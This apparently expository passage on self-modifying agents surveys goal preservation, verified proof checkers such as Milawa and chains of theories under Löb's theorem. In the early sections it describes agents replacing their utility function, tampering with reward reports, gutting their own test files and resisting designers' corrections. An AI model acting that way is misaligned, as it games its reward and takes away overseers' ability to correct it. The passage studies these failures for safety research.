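In one example, a program plays chess through a text interface and is meant to maximise a reward for winning. It discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1.

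Suppose the program plays one game per step, a win counts 1 and a loss 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The program now wins 60 per cent of its games. After the change, it would rate every move equally, so it would play at random and win, say, 10 per cent. Winning every game is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so winning 60 per cent of games forever is worth 6.

| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of changing it | Choice |
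|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | Changes it |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 | Keeps it |

The hedonistic agent counts every later game as 1, even the ones it loses. The ignorant agent expects to keep winning 60 per cent of the time. The realistic agent counts 0.6 for the current game, which it plays as before, and 10 per cent of the remaining 9, or 0.9, for all later games together.

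Everitt and colleagues prove general versions of all three results. A hedonistic agent can always reach the highest possible value by adopting a utility function that returns 1 whatever happens. An ignorant agent assigns the same value to every self-modification, so it may damage itself by accident. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every later version will also act optimally according to the original utility function.

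The proof for realistic agents uses induction on the number of steps. If a successor would act worse than the present version after some observation, installing it has a lower expected value than keeping the original policy, because the agent gives every possible observation a positive probability. An optimal agent therefore doesn't install it. The result covers only situations that the agent can reach by following its own choices. A successor might act badly in other situations, but they would never arise.

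Hibbard had obtained a weaker result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), for an agent that modifies itself only if doing so strictly increases the expected value. Everitt and colleagues point out that this result also holds for ignorant agents, because they are indifferent to every modification and so never see a strict increase. Under their own theorem, a realistic agent's modifications are harmless however it breaks ties.

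The sorter's gate made the hedonistic mistake by testing the new version against the emptied test file. With the old file, it would have made the ignorant mistake and still accepted the new version, which sorted all thousand lists correctly. To reject the change, the gate would have had to check which later changes an empty test file would let through.

The Gödel machine evaluates rewrites in the realistic way, because its target theorem uses the present utility function and covers whatever the new program will do. But the machine has to prove what its successor will do, while the agent in the model of Everitt and colleagues already knows this. Their theorem therefore doesn't remove the Löbian obstacle.

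### When judging by the present goal is not enough

A realistic agent can still have good reason to give up its goal. Everitt and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the environment responds only to the agent's actions in the world, not to its internal changes. Suppose the chess program's opponents can read its code, and resign 80 per cent of their games against a program that doesn't have winning as its goal. Changing the goal now gives 0.6 + 0.8 × 9 = 7.8 expected wins, compared with 6 for keeping it, so the realistic agent changes it. Schmidhuber's rule would also allow this change, provided the machine could prove that it leads to more wins.

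Keeping the utility function doesn't ensure that the agent does what its designers intended. Everitt and colleagues note that their result does not rule out the chess program tampering with the software that reports its rewards, which would leave the utility function unchanged but give it false input.

A realistic agent also preserves its designers' mistakes. If the designers find an error in the utility function and try to correct it, the agent will resist, because the correction scores badly by the uncorrected function. An agent whose utility function is supposed to change as it learns may prefer to modify itself so that it no longer learns. It may also remove a rule that makes it explore, if exploring lowers its expected utility.

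### Whether any standard survives if the tests can change

Perrier (2026), in *Deconstructing Superintelligence*, argues that a system that can edit its own evaluators has no unconditional standard for whether it is still the same system. He models the system with three linear operators on its possible states: *U* updates the system, *D* applies the tests it uses to tell its features apart, and *R* produces its description of itself. If an update affects the tests, *UD* may differ from *DU*, so the order of testing and updating can matter. Perrier proves that when it does, a self-description built from those tests will usually depend on the order too, unless the differences cancel out.

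The system has what Perrier calls unconditional identity only if all three operators preserve some division of its states into two parts. Otherwise its identity is only "supplemental", that is, relative to a standard that somebody else holds fixed. Perrier claims that systems actively changing their own tests have no unconditional identity.

The claim doesn't follow, because an update can change some tests without changing others. Suppose a system has three basic states. *U* swaps the first two, while *D* leaves the first unchanged and reverses the sign of the second. Both leave the third unchanged. The order of *U* and *D* matters for the first two states, but both operators keep those two separate from the third. If *R* is the same as *D*, the system has unconditional identity by Perrier's definition. Similarly, a sorter could keep revising its speed test without ever changing its correctness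 test.

In Schmidhuber's design, a Gödel machine can rewrite even the background for its proofs of benefit, so it could eventually have a different utility function, axioms and searcher. Perrier treats this background as unchanged and therefore counts the machine among the systems that do have a fixed standard. If the first proof was correct, the original goal would still have governed the whole series of rewrites, because that proof had to take all the later changes into account.

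## Verifying a new proof checker with the old one

A program whose gate never changes can stay correct, but it can never improve the gate. Milawa, a theorem prover that Jared Davis wrote at the University of Texas, can replace the part of its gate that checks proofs. Before Milawa uses a new checker, the old one must accept a proof that the new checker agrees with it. This proof doesn't have to establish that either checker is right, so it takes no stronger axioms than Milawa had at the start.

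### Two claims about a new checker

Suppose a program's present checker accepts exactly the proofs of a theory T, and the program is considering a new checker N. It could try to prove either of two claims about every sentence φ:

- **Fidelity:** if N accepts something as a proof of φ, then φ has a proof in T.
- **Truth:** if N accepts something as a proof of φ, then φ.

The word "fidelity" comes from Davis's *A Self-Verifying Theorem Prover* (2009). T can often prove this claim because it only concerns how to turn one kind of text into another. For example, Milawa's basic rules have no single step from "A or B" to "B or A". But they allow "not A or A" as a line in any proof, and they include a rule called cut, which derives "B or C" from "A or B" and "not A or C". Taking C to be A gives "B or A". So if N accepts the swap as one step, a mechanical procedure can expand every proof that N accepts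 into one that uses only the basic rules. T can prove this by induction on proof length, without assuming that anything it proves is true.

The second claim, that every statement N accepts a proof of is true, is much harder to prove. If N accepts every proof that the old checker does, this claim implies the soundness schema for T, so by Löb's theorem a consistent T cannot prove it.

The difference matters once N is in use. Suppose T has proved N's fidelity, and N accepts a text *x* as a proof of φ, the sentence "this program sorts every list". T can prove that N accepts *x*, since checking this is a finite computation. By fidelity, T then proves □φ, but it still lacks the step from □φ to φ.

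The program could avoid that step by expanding *x* into a full proof in T, but then N would save it no work. Milawa instead has a built-in rule that treats whatever N accepts as a theorem once the old checker has accepted a proof of N's fidelity. This is like the change Weaver suggested, which lets a machine act on □A as well as on A. The rule is part of the program's code, not an axiom of T. If the fidelity claim is true, the rule adds no new theorems, because everything N accepts already has a proof in T. The soundness schema would add new theorems, including the consistency of T.

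The rule is unsafe for some consistent theories. For example, PA with the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" proves that every sentence has a proof, so it would prove the fidelity of a checker that accepts anything as a proof of any sentence, even 0 = 1. Anyone who builds in the rule needs to be confident that whenever T proves that a proof exists, one does.

### Milawa's eleven levels

*The reflective Milawa theorem prover is sound* (Davis and Myreen, 2015) describes Milawa's kernel, which is 1,700 lines of Lisp. The first 800 lines define the original checker, Level 1, which accepts only the most basic steps. The rest handles commands to prove a theorem, define a function or switch to a new checker. The kernel carries out a switch only if the user has already proved that the new checker is faithful to Level 1. The new checker doesn't have to accept everything the old one did. Davis and Myreen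 point out that installing one that rejects every proof would be safe but useless.

Switching is meant to make proofs shorter. Level 11 is a full theorem prover, which can simplify formulas, split a problem into cases and apply a long series of such methods as a single step. A proof of its fidelity in Level 1 steps was far too large for Davis's computers, so he added new kinds of step gradually. Level 2 accepts 26 further rules of elementary logic, such as the swap above. Level 3 adds rules about equality and basic functions, Levels 4 to 7 build up to splitting into cases, and Levels 8 to 10 introduce methods for rewriting formulas.

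The proof of Level 2's fidelity, written entirely in Level 1 steps, contains 4,188 theorems and takes up 1.7 gigabytes. About 80 per cent of its definitions and theorems come from general libraries and are not specifically about Level 2. The proofs for all the levels contain 13,563 theorems and take up 8.4 gigabytes.

Davis and Myreen compared the levels by proving the same result at each one and measuring the size of each proof in conses, the pairs from which Lisp builds its data.

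| Level | Size (million conses) | Time to check (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8,289 | 31,451 |
| 3 | 4,310 | 5,323 |
| 6 | 426 | 2,737 |
| 9 | 129 | 440 |
| 11 | 27 | 163 |

The Level 2 proof took nearly nine hours to check, while the Level 11 proof took less than three minutes. An attempt to build a Level 1 proof failed after using more than 25 gigabytes of memory.

Davis wrote that using a prover to verify its own fidelity would be unconvincing, "like asking someone 'Do you ever lie?'" He used Level 11 to find the fidelity proofs before there was any reason to trust it, but this did no harm because he translated each proof into a form that the level below could check.

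Every fidelity claim refers to Level 1, even when a later level checks its proof, so small departures cannot build up from one level to the next. Unlike on Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's ladder, the theory does not get weaker with each change, so there is no limit on the number of switches. However, later checkers can prove only what Level 1 could prove with enough time and memory.

The new checker is verified relative to the old one. In *Milawa*, Moore describes the prover as sound in the sense that it is faithful to a trusted proof checker. If Level 11 accepts a formula, a Level 1 proof of it exists, though it may be too long to write out. But if one of the original axioms were false, all eleven levels could accept the same false theorems.

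The fidelity claim is about a function defined in Milawa's logic, but the kernel runs a Lisp program. If the two differed, the proof would be about the wrong checker, so the kernel creates the Lisp program from the logical definition. Some functions in the logic, such as one that picks out a proof of any provable formula, have no corresponding program. For these, the kernel installs a program that stops with an error message.

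The sorter could use the same method. Its gate could require a proof in PA that a new version sorts every list and leaves the gate unchanged, except that the version may install a new proof checker if it has proved that checker faithful to the original PA checker. If PA is sound, every later version will sort correctly, by the same induction that worked when the whole gate was fixed. The rule for installing checkers must still stay fixed, as it does in Milawa.

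### From the kernel down to machine code

Absolute verification would show that what Milawa proves is true. Milawa's own logic is too weak for this, so Davis and Myreen used higher-order logic (HOL), a stronger logic which allows general statements about functions and sets as well as individual objects. With HOL4, a theorem prover for this logic, they proved that Milawa's axioms and rules are sound, that the kernel follows them, and that the software underneath runs the kernel correctly.

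For the last part, they wrote a new Lisp system, Jitawa, with 8,200 verified machine instructions. Ordinary Lisp systems are far larger than the provers that run on them, and people who use most provers assume that such software works. Jitawa took five days to run through all of Milawa's levels, about eight times as long as a standard Lisp system.

The proof that switching is safe relies on the fact that, at every stage, the current checker accepts only formulas provable in Milawa's logic. Level 1 has this property, and the kernel's test before each switch guarantees that the next checker has it too. A proof in HOL also shows that everything provable in Milawa's logic is true, so Milawa never prints a false theorem, whichever checkers its user has installed.

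The final theorem is that Milawa, running on Jitawa, either prints only true formulas or stops with an error message. A program that always stopped with an error would satisfy this too. Davis and Myreen ruled that out by running Milawa through all its levels without an error.

Verifying Milawa revealed no flaw that would have let it prove something false, but it did reveal two minor bugs that careful readers of the short kernel had missed. Both appear in the text of Davis's dissertation. One was a harmless omission from a table, and the other let the kernel accept badly formed definitions.

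Some trust is still necessary. HOL4 might have a bug, the model of the processor might be wrong, or the definition of truth for Milawa's formulas might not match what Davis and Myreen intended. They also trusted about 200 lines of unverified C code and the operating system. The work on Milawa and Jitawa took about four person-years, and they expected that verifying a mainstream prover this way would be considerably harder.

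### Verifying a checker in its own logic

Higher-order logic (HOL) is stronger than Milawa's logic, so Davis and Myreen needed no new axioms to prove Milawa sound. Anyone using HOL to prove that a checker for HOL is sound has to add an assumption or prove something weaker.

Harrison (2006), in *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*, did both. HOL Light is a prover for higher-order logic with a kernel of about 400 lines. Harrison used it to prove two results:

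- HOL with one added axiom proves that ordinary HOL is consistent.
- Ordinary HOL proves that HOL without its axiom of infinity is consistent.

The axiom of infinity states that there are infinitely many basic objects. Without it, every type of object in HOL can be a finite set, and the natural numbers are enough to model them all. With it, a model has to include an infinite set, the set of all its subsets, the set of all subsets of that, and so on. HOL cannot prove that any one set is large enough to contain all these. Harrison's added axiom supplies a set that is larger than the set of natural numbers and larger than the set of all subsets of any smaller set. Standard set theory proves that such a set exists, so the assumption is mild.

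The second result is useful even though it concerns a weaker logic, because almost all the implementation bugs in HOL Light and related provers had involved renaming variables, and Harrison noted that such bugs lead to contradictions with or without the axiom of infinity. A bug might also have let HOL Light accept invalid proofs of these results. Harrison thought this unlikely, and pointed out that Isabelle/HOL, which has a different internal design, could recheck the proofs.

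Harrison verified a detailed model of the kernel, not the actual code, and left out the rules for definitions. *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic* (Kumar, Arthan and colleagues, 2016) extended the soundness proof to include them. In 2022 Oskar Abrahamsson and colleagues completed Candle, a version of HOL Light that, like Milawa, is proved correct down to its machine code. They built it with CakeML, a programming language whose compiler is verified in HOL4.

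Verifying a checker for the prover Coq, now called Rocq, requires a different assumption. Coq's checker often has to decide whether two expressions are equal by simplifying both until no more steps are possible. Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues wrote a checker for a large part of Coq's language and proved in Coq that it follows the language's rules. Their proof assumes normalisation, which means that this simplification always ends. Even a proof that the checker follows the rules needs this assumption, because without it the checker might run forever. If Coq is consistent, it cannot prove normalisation for its whole language, because normalisation implies consistency. By 2025 the team had also proved that their checker accepts everything the rules allow in the part of the language it covers.

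Mario Carneiro wrote Lean4Lean, a checker for the prover Lean, in Lean itself. When he presented it in 2024, it could already check Lean's main mathematical library, but the proof that it correctly implements Lean's rules was unfinished.

### Replacing the installation rule too

In *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, Fallenstein and Kumar (2015) wanted to verify programs that may replace even their rule for accepting replacements. Their example is an operating system that can install new versions of itself but must never overwrite a certain file. If every new version must either keep the old installation mechanism or have none, the system's designers need to show only once that statements with accepted proofs are true, but if a new version may bring its own mechanism, they need an argument they can repeat for each new mechanism.

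Fallenstein and Kumar began with a single step. They worked in HOL4 with two copies of higher-order logic, proving theorems in the outer copy, which describes the inner one. Earlier work had shown that every theorem of the inner logic is true in every model of that logic. They wrote a program that takes a sentence φ and constructs a model in which the inner version of φ means the same as φ does in the outer logic. If the inner logic proves its version of φ, that version is true in this model, so φ holds in the outer logic.

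The program therefore produces, for nearly any chosen φ, a theorem of the form "if φ is provable, then φ". This works even when φ is false, in which case the theorem implies that φ has no proof. The outer logic must assume that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. This assumption is much stronger than Harrison's axiom, because ZFC cannot prove that such a cardinal exists. Fallenstein and Kumar acknowledge that the assumption is stronger than they needed, but chose it because set theorists understand it well.

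This step cannot simply be repeated, because proofs in the inner logic may not use the assumption about the cardinal. If the outer logic assumes two such cardinals, the inner proofs may assume one, and if it assumes *n* + 1, they may assume *n*. As with the ladder of soundness schemas, each replacement would leave one fewer large cardinal to assume.

To avoid fixing the number of rungs in advance, Fallenstein and Kumar left it as a variable *t*, much as the constant κ does in some infinite chains of theories. A version of the operating system is safe for *t* updates if it behaves safely and so do all the versions that can follow it in up to *t* replacements. The installation mechanism accepts a new version only with a proof of this statement:

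*For every t, if there are t nested inaccessible cardinals, then the new version is safe for t updates.*

Suppose we assume four nested cardinals and want to show that the first version is safe for four updates. We need a separate proof that it behaves safely before any replacement. Any version it installs must then be safe for three updates. The mechanism has a proof that three cardinals are enough for this, and the fourth lets us infer that the proof's conclusion is true. The same argument works for every *t*, so the first version meets the condition it imposes on its successors. A successor can therefore use the same mechanism and the same condition, with no loss of strength.

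The designers still have to assume, outside the system, that there are *t* nested inaccessible cardinals for every *t*. Fallenstein and Kumar note that this follows from the existence of a Mahlo cardinal, a still larger kind of infinite number that set theorists often study.

They also suggested an extensible prover that would go further than Milawa, which accepts a new checker only if everything the new checker accepts already has a proof in the old logic. Their method could instead require that everything the new checker accepts is true, so a later checker might prove more than the first. They left this prover and a working self-modifying program for future work.

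An outside reviewer criticised the paper for stopping there, in an assessment of MIRI papers commissioned by the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. The reviewer observed that the paper was motivated by programs that update themselves but didn't test its method on one, so the method might fail at scale in ways that were hard to foresee. The paper also seemed to lack a checker that could run on actual proofs inside HOL, which a self-updating program would need. Soares (2016), of MIRI, agreed with this assessment in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews* and reported that Kumar was leading a follow-on project, but that progress was slow because HOL itself needed further development.

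The paper therefore shows that the logical step works and that a program can produce the necessary proofs automatically. It provides less evidence about running systems than Milawa does, because Milawa installed ten new checkers and used them.

Open Philanthropy's advisers doubted that the problem mattered for AI. One expected AI systems to use logic when it helped but not to reason mainly by proving theorems. Another thought that systems that reason with probabilities and judge their own reliability from the kinds of evidence people use would probably avoid the difficulty. Soares agreed with much of this. He said the purpose was to understand how a system can reason reliably about itself and to encourage better tools for verifying systems that change, and that building practical AI from theorem provers was "in no way the goal".

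A reviewer also asked whether there were easier ways round the obstacle, such as adding enough soundness axioms for any finite number of successors, or improving some of a program's components while preserving certain fairly weak properties. Soares replied that finite methods help "in a sense" but miss the underlying problem, and that MIRI had tried a modular approach and found that it didn't help. Milawa is a partial counterexample to the second answer. Fidelity is one such weak property, and it was enough for Milawa to replace its proof checker ten times. It would not be enough if the successor had to accept theorems that the program's own theory cannot prove.

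## Chains of theories in which each trusts the next

A program that starts on a finite ladder of theories at T₇ can justify seven rewrites and no more. The limit would disappear if the ladder had no bottom, so that every theory had another one to pass on. Say that one theory trusts another if it proves the soundness schema for it, in the form that covers all values of a variable at once: ∀*x* (□φ(*x*) → φ(*x*)). The simplest bottomless ladder is a sequence T₀, T₁, T₂, … in which

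Tₙ = PA + the soundness schema for Tₙ₊₁.

The program starts with T₀, its successor uses T₁, and so on. Each theory contains PA, so no successor ever falls below that.

### Why the simplest chain fails

The diagonal lemma can produce such a sequence, although the definition looks circular because the axioms of T₀ refer to T₁, whose axioms refer to T₂, and so on without end. But Löb's theorem implies, by a short argument, that every theory in the sequence is inconsistent.

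Suppose PA proves that every theory in the chain is inconsistent. Each Tₙ contains PA, so Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is inconsistent. But Tₙ also proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, by an instance of the soundness schema. So every Tₙ is inconsistent. This argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves "if PA proves that every theory in the chain is inconsistent, then every theory in the chain is inconsistent". By Löb's theorem, PA proves that every theory in the chain is inconsistent. Since PA is sound, they all are.

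Stiennon's *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined* reaches the same result by another route. It writes up work that Will Sawin and Benja Fallenstein did at a MIRI workshop in December 2013. They showed that any two sequences of theories that fit a circular definition of this kind prove the same theorems. A sequence of inconsistent theories fits this particular definition, because PA plus the claim that an inconsistent theory is sound is itself inconsistent. So no sequence of consistent theories fits it.

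Replacing proof with truth doesn't avoid the inconsistency. *Waterfall Truth Predicates* considers a chain of truth predicates in which each applies to sentences whose only truth predicates come later in the chain. The naive theory of these predicates can prove at each level that the next is sound, so it contains the inconsistent chain of theories.

### Herreshoff's conditional trust

Marcello Herreshoff found a way to repair the chain, which appears in his 2013 draft with Yudkowsky. Each theory trusts the next only on a condition, written ψ(*n*), which says that the number *n* does not code a proof of a contradiction in ZF (ZFC without the axiom of choice). The extra axioms of Tₙ are now

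ψ(*n*) → ∀*x* (□ₙ₊₁φ(*x*) → φ(*x*)),

where □ₙ₊₁ stands for provability in Tₙ₊₁.

If ZF is consistent, the condition holds for every *n*, and PA can prove it for any particular *n* by checking what *n* codes. So T₀ trusts T₁, T₁ trusts T₂, and so on. But PA cannot prove the condition for all *n* at once, because that would amount to proving that ZF is consistent. This limitation blocks the argument that ruled out the simple chain.

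The proof that T₀ is consistent starts inside ZF. Suppose ZF is inconsistent, and let *n* be the smallest number that codes a proof of a contradiction. Then ψ(*n*) is false, so the extra axioms of Tₙ add nothing to PA. Tₙ₋₁ is therefore PA plus the soundness schema for PA, and T₀ is the result of starting from PA and adding the soundness schema for the previous theory *n* times. ZF proves that every theory built this way in finitely many steps is consistent. So ZF proves that if ZF is inconsistent, T₀ is consistent.

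The contrapositive is that if T₀ is inconsistent, ZF is consistent. Suppose T₀ were inconsistent. ZF could then prove this from the derivation of the contradiction, and so prove its own consistency. By Gödel's second theorem, ZF would then be inconsistent. So if ZF is consistent, T₀ is too. T₀ proves that T₁ is consistent, and because this is a Π1 statement and T₀ is consistent, it is true. The same step then shows that T₂ and every later theory are consistent.

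The drawback is that every theory in the chain proves that ZF is inconsistent. Let A be the statement that some number codes a proof of a contradiction in ZF, and suppose PA proves that every theory in the chain proves A. Then Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ proves A. If ψ(*n*) holds, the axioms of Tₙ let us infer A from this. If it doesn't, *n* codes a proof of a contradiction in ZF, so A is true. Tₙ therefore proves A in either case, and Löb's theorem again lets us drop the supposition.

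The theories are therefore consistent but unsound, assuming that ZF is consistent. Consistency is enough for Π1 specifications, but the theories can be wrong about whether something will eventually happen.

The chain also brings back the procrastination paradox, in which an agent keeps putting off pressing a button because it trusts its successor. *Vingean Reflection* (2015), a list of open problems from a MIRI summer workshop, reports that Herreshoff's chain fails this test. The false theorem about ZF helps explain why. According to T₀, the chain is finite and ends in PA at the first number that codes a contradiction in ZF. An agent with only PA would have to press the button, so T₀ proves that waiting is fine. But every agent waits, because no such number exists.

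Logicians had studied such chains long before. Visser (1988), in *A descending hierarchy of reflection principles*, constructed one in which every theory includes the assumption that the next is sound. He called such theories "thoroughly ungrounded", since each rests on a presumption about the next, and the chain has no end.

### A chain of sound theories

A program with a Π1 specification doesn't need its successor's theory to be right about everything. Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, uses this to remove the false theorem. The note describes work with Paul Christiano at the December 2013 workshop. Each theory adds a single axiom to PA:

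Tₙ = PA + (ψ(*n*) → Tₙ₊₁ is consistent),

where ψ(*n*) now refers to ZFC. Herreshoff's consistency argument works here with almost no change. Soundness follows at once, because if Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, the one axiom that Tₙ adds to PA is true.

Each theory proves that all the Π1 theorems of the next are true. Their truth follows from the next theory's consistency, by an argument that PA can carry out.

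An agent can use this chain whenever "action *b* achieves the goal" is a Π1 statement. In Fallenstein's example, the goal is to not destroy the world, and a bounded calculation can determine whether the world still exists at any given time. The sorter's gate could also use the chain for a specification that sets a deadline for each list length.

Fallenstein and Soares extend the method to agents that maximise discounted utility. Let *u*(*a*, *t*) be the expected utility at time *t* of taking action *a* now, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let γₜ be the weight that the agent gives to time *t*, where all the weights together have a finite sum. To justify *a* over the fallback action *f*, the agent has to prove that

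Σ γₜ·*u*(*a*, *t*) ≥ Σ γₜ·*u*(*f*, *t*).

Both sums are infinite, so no finite calculation checks this directly. But it is equivalent to the claim that, for all *m* and *k*,

(Σ γₜ·*u*(*a*, *t*) up to *m*) + (Σ γₜ after *m*) ≥ (Σ γₜ·*u*(*f*, *t*) up to *k*).

The left side is calculated as if *a* does as well as possible after time *m*, and the right side as if *f* gets nothing after time *k*. If the weights, their total and the utilities are all computable fractions, each case can be checked by a finite calculation, so the whole claim is Π1.

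Suppose the weights are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the action yields 0.4 at every step and the fallback yields 0.5. Four steps are enough to show that the action is worse. By then the action has yielded 0.375 and can yield at most another 0.0625, for a total of 0.4375, while the fallback has already yielded about 0.469.

An agent on this chain passes the procrastination test by pressing the button. "Somebody will press the button" is not a Π1 statement, so T₀ does not trust T₁ about it, and the agent can't justify waiting by relying on T₁.

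The theories get weaker along the chain. Tₙ proves everything that Tₙ₊₁ proves, and also that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent, which Tₙ₊₁ cannot prove. One standard measure of a theory's strength is its proof-theoretic ordinal, a kind of infinite number. Ordinals cannot keep decreasing forever, so from some point in the chain onwards, all the theories have the same ordinal even though they keep getting weaker. Fallenstein conjectured that every theory in the chain has the same ordinal as PA.

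### What a chain must leave unproved

The Löb argument against the simple chain needed only two facts: every theory contains PA, and each proves that the next is consistent. The argument therefore applies to any chain, however it is built, if PA can prove both facts for the chain as a whole.

The logician Haim Gaifman once asked whether a program could list an endless chain of consistent theories in which each proves the consistency of the next. Harvey Friedman, Craig Smoryński and Robert Solovay independently answered him. Łełyk and Walsh (2025), in *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies*, state the answer in two halves:

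- A program can list a sequence of sound theories, all containing PA, in which each proves that the next is consistent.
- No program can list a sequence of consistent theories containing PA for which PA proves the general statement "for every *n*, Tₙ proves that Tₙ₊₁ is consistent".

So chains like Fallenstein's had a precedent. The second half does not apply to them because they don't satisfy one of its hypotheses, that PA can prove that the chain descends. For each *n* separately, PA proves that *n* is not a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, and so proves that Tₙ proves the next theory consistent. But PA has no proof that this holds for every *n*. Herreshoff's chain doesn't satisfy the hypothesis either.

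The first agent in such a chain can justify its successor, but it cannot prove in PA that every later agent will be able to justify another. Only someone who accepts that ZFC is consistent can see that the chain can continue indefinitely.

Pakhomov and Walsh (2018), in *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis*, investigated how much more the theories in a chain could prove about one another. A Π2 statement has the form "for every number there is another that passes some mechanical check". An example is "this program halts on every list". A Π3 statement adds another "for every" after the "there is". A theory is Π3-sound if all its Π3 theorems are true, or equivalently if it is consistent with every true Π2 statement.

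They proved that no program can list a chain that starts with a Π3-sound theory and in which each theory proves that the next is Π3-sound. This time it makes no difference whether PA can prove that the chain descends. Suppose there were such a chain:

1. The statement that the rest of the chain, from T₁ on, descends in the required way is a true Π2 statement. For every *n*, there is a proof in Tₙ that Tₙ₊₁ is Π3-sound.
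2. T₀ is Π3-sound, so it remains consistent when this statement is added to it.
3. T₀ also proves that T₁ is Π3-sound. With the added statement, it therefore proves that such a chain exists, namely the one that starts at T₁.
4. So the assumption that a chain exists is consistent with basic arithmetic. Steps 1 to 3 derived this from the assumption itself, which means that basic arithmetic plus the assumption proves its own consistency.

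By Gödel's second theorem, basic arithmetic refutes the assumption. A listable chain in which each theory fully trusts the next must therefore start with an unsound theory. Replacing Herreshoff's condition about ZF with any other would not have made all the theories sound.

Each theory in a chain can trust the next about Π2 statements, such as "the sorter halts on every list". Pakhomov and Walsh constructed a chain in which every Π2 statement that a theory proves is true, and each theory proves that this holds for the next. If one of these theories proves that somebody will press the button, then somebody will, so an agent that waits because of that proof is right to do so.

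This chain has drawbacks too. It is built on elementary arithmetic, which is weaker than PA, and each theory adds a false axiom, although one more complicated than any Π2 statement. Part of the axiom is the claim that a certain stronger theory proves that some program halts when in fact it runs forever. To trust its successor, Tₙ must first show that no number up to *n* codes such a proof. In Pakhomov and Walsh's proof, this means taking every program that the stronger theory proves to halt by a proof with a code up to *n*, and confirming that the program does halt, which could take an enormous number of steps.

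Antonio Montalbán and Volodymyr Shavrukov separately asked whether a sequence too complicated for any program to list could avoid the Π3 limit. Łełyk and Walsh found that the answer depends on how a formula of arithmetic describes the sequence. If the formula defines the axioms of each theory, a chain exists whose description is only slightly more complex than a program's list. If it instead defines a code number for each theory, the description has to be more complex still. Neither kind of chain helps a self-modifying program much, because a parent has to prove the soundness of the axioms that its successor's code will list, and Pakhomov and Walsh's theorem applies to every chain that a program can list.

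### One theory with an unspecified number of steps

Another of Fallenstein's constructions keeps the same theory throughout. It first appeared in *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1* (2012), which tests it on a simple game. In each round, an opponent proposes a program, and the player can accept it, stop with the winnings so far, or self-destruct. If the player accepts, the winnings double and the accepted program makes the next choice. A program should therefore accept only programs that don't self-destruct, and that accept only programs that don't self-destruct, and so on.

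Call a program safe for *n* steps if no series of up to *n* such handovers can lead from it to self-destruction. The idea is to add a new constant, κ, to the language of PA, without saying which number it stands for. An agent accepts a program only if its theory proves that the program is safe for κ steps. The theory consists of PA and, for each formula φ, the axiom

∀*x* (if φ(*x*) is provable in this theory and κ > 0, then φ(*x*) holds with κ − 1 in place of κ).

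This theory does trust itself, but each use of that trust lowers κ by one. Löb's theorem does not rule it out because the theory cannot prove that κ > 0. If φ is 0 = 1, the axiom implies only that the theory is consistent if κ > 0.

*How to cheat Löb's Theorem* (2012) shows by induction that every theorem is true whichever number κ stands for. If κ is 0, the new axioms have no content, so all the theorems are true. Now suppose they are all true when κ is *n*. Then if the theory proves φ, φ is true when κ is *n*. When κ is *n* + 1, κ − 1 is *n*, so the axiom about φ is true. The theorems are therefore true when κ is *n* + 1.

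An agent with this theory can approve an exact copy of itself. If κ is 0, there is nothing to prove. Otherwise, the copy will accept a program *p* only if the theory proves that *p* is safe for κ steps, and the axiom then implies that *p* is safe for κ − 1 steps. The copy doesn't self-destruct, and the handover to *p* takes one step, so the copy is safe for κ steps. By the same argument, the agent can approve a version that searches longer for proofs, the change that the sorter could not justify in PA.

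Fallenstein's first proof had a mistake. The second version still lacked the variable *x*, which the argument needs because the agent has to reason about every program *p* that its copy might accept. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft includes it.

The agent gives up any proof of safety for all time. We can see from outside that every program it accepts is safe for a thousand steps, for a million and for any other number, because its theorems are true for every value of κ. The agent itself proves only "safe for κ steps". The theory is a conservative extension of PA. Replacing κ with 0 throughout a proof turns each new axiom into something PA already proves, so any theorem that doesn't mention κ is a theorem of PA. The agent can therefore prove no more than PA can about how any particular program behaves in the long run.

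The same feature protects it from procrastination. Suppose the goal is for somebody to press the button within κ steps. A proof that waiting is acceptable would have to hold even when κ is 0 and no steps remain. No such proof exists, so the agent presses the button now. Fallenstein and Kumar apply the same idea with a variable number of large cardinals.

Readers of Fallenstein's post pointed out that a player can win the game more easily by accepting only programs provably equivalent to itself. Yudkowsky objected that this rule treats self-modification differently from every other action. An agent that built a copy of itself out of transistors, for example, would have no reason to trust the copy. He added that if a parent has to know exactly what its offspring will do, the offspring can't be smarter than the parent. Another commenter disputed this by describing a version of the game in which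 later programs get more computing time than the first and the equivalence rule still works. But the rule excludes any successor that behaves differently, including one that makes better choices.

### How the three constructions compare

| | Herreshoff's chain | The theory with κ | Fallenstein's sound chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength | Falls at each step, but not below PA | Stays the same | Falls at each step, but not below PA |
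| What it trusts the successor about | All statements | All statements, with κ lowered by 1, if κ > 0 | Π1 statements |
| Soundness | Unsound: proves that ZF is inconsistent | True for every value of κ | Sound |
| Procrastination paradox | Can wait for ever | Presses the button | Presses the button |

Two of the three available solutions avoid both the Löbian obstacle and the procrastination paradox, so by 2015 these tests no longer revealed the solutions' flaws. *Vingean Reflection* therefore proposes harder tests. It also raises the question of how to extend the methods to probabilities and more complicated decisions.

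In the notebook problem, an agent runs short of memory and writes its theorems in a notebook. When it later reads φ there, it can infer that it once proved φ, but not that φ is true, so it has to find the proof again. Weaver's rule lets a machine act on □φ ("φ is provable") as if it had proved φ. This solves the notebook problem if the rule applies to any number of boxes, as in □□φ.

The rule doesn't solve the imitation problem, in which an agent facing a hard decision sees a copy of itself, in the same situation, choose action *a*. The agent can prove that its copy takes only actions the copy has proved safe, so it could save time by choosing *a* too. But it can't tell how many boxes were in front of the statement its copy proved, so it has no particular statement to act on. The chains of theories don't help either, because they let an agent trust a successor but not an equal. An agent with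 κ trusts its copy about later decisions, but not about the present one.

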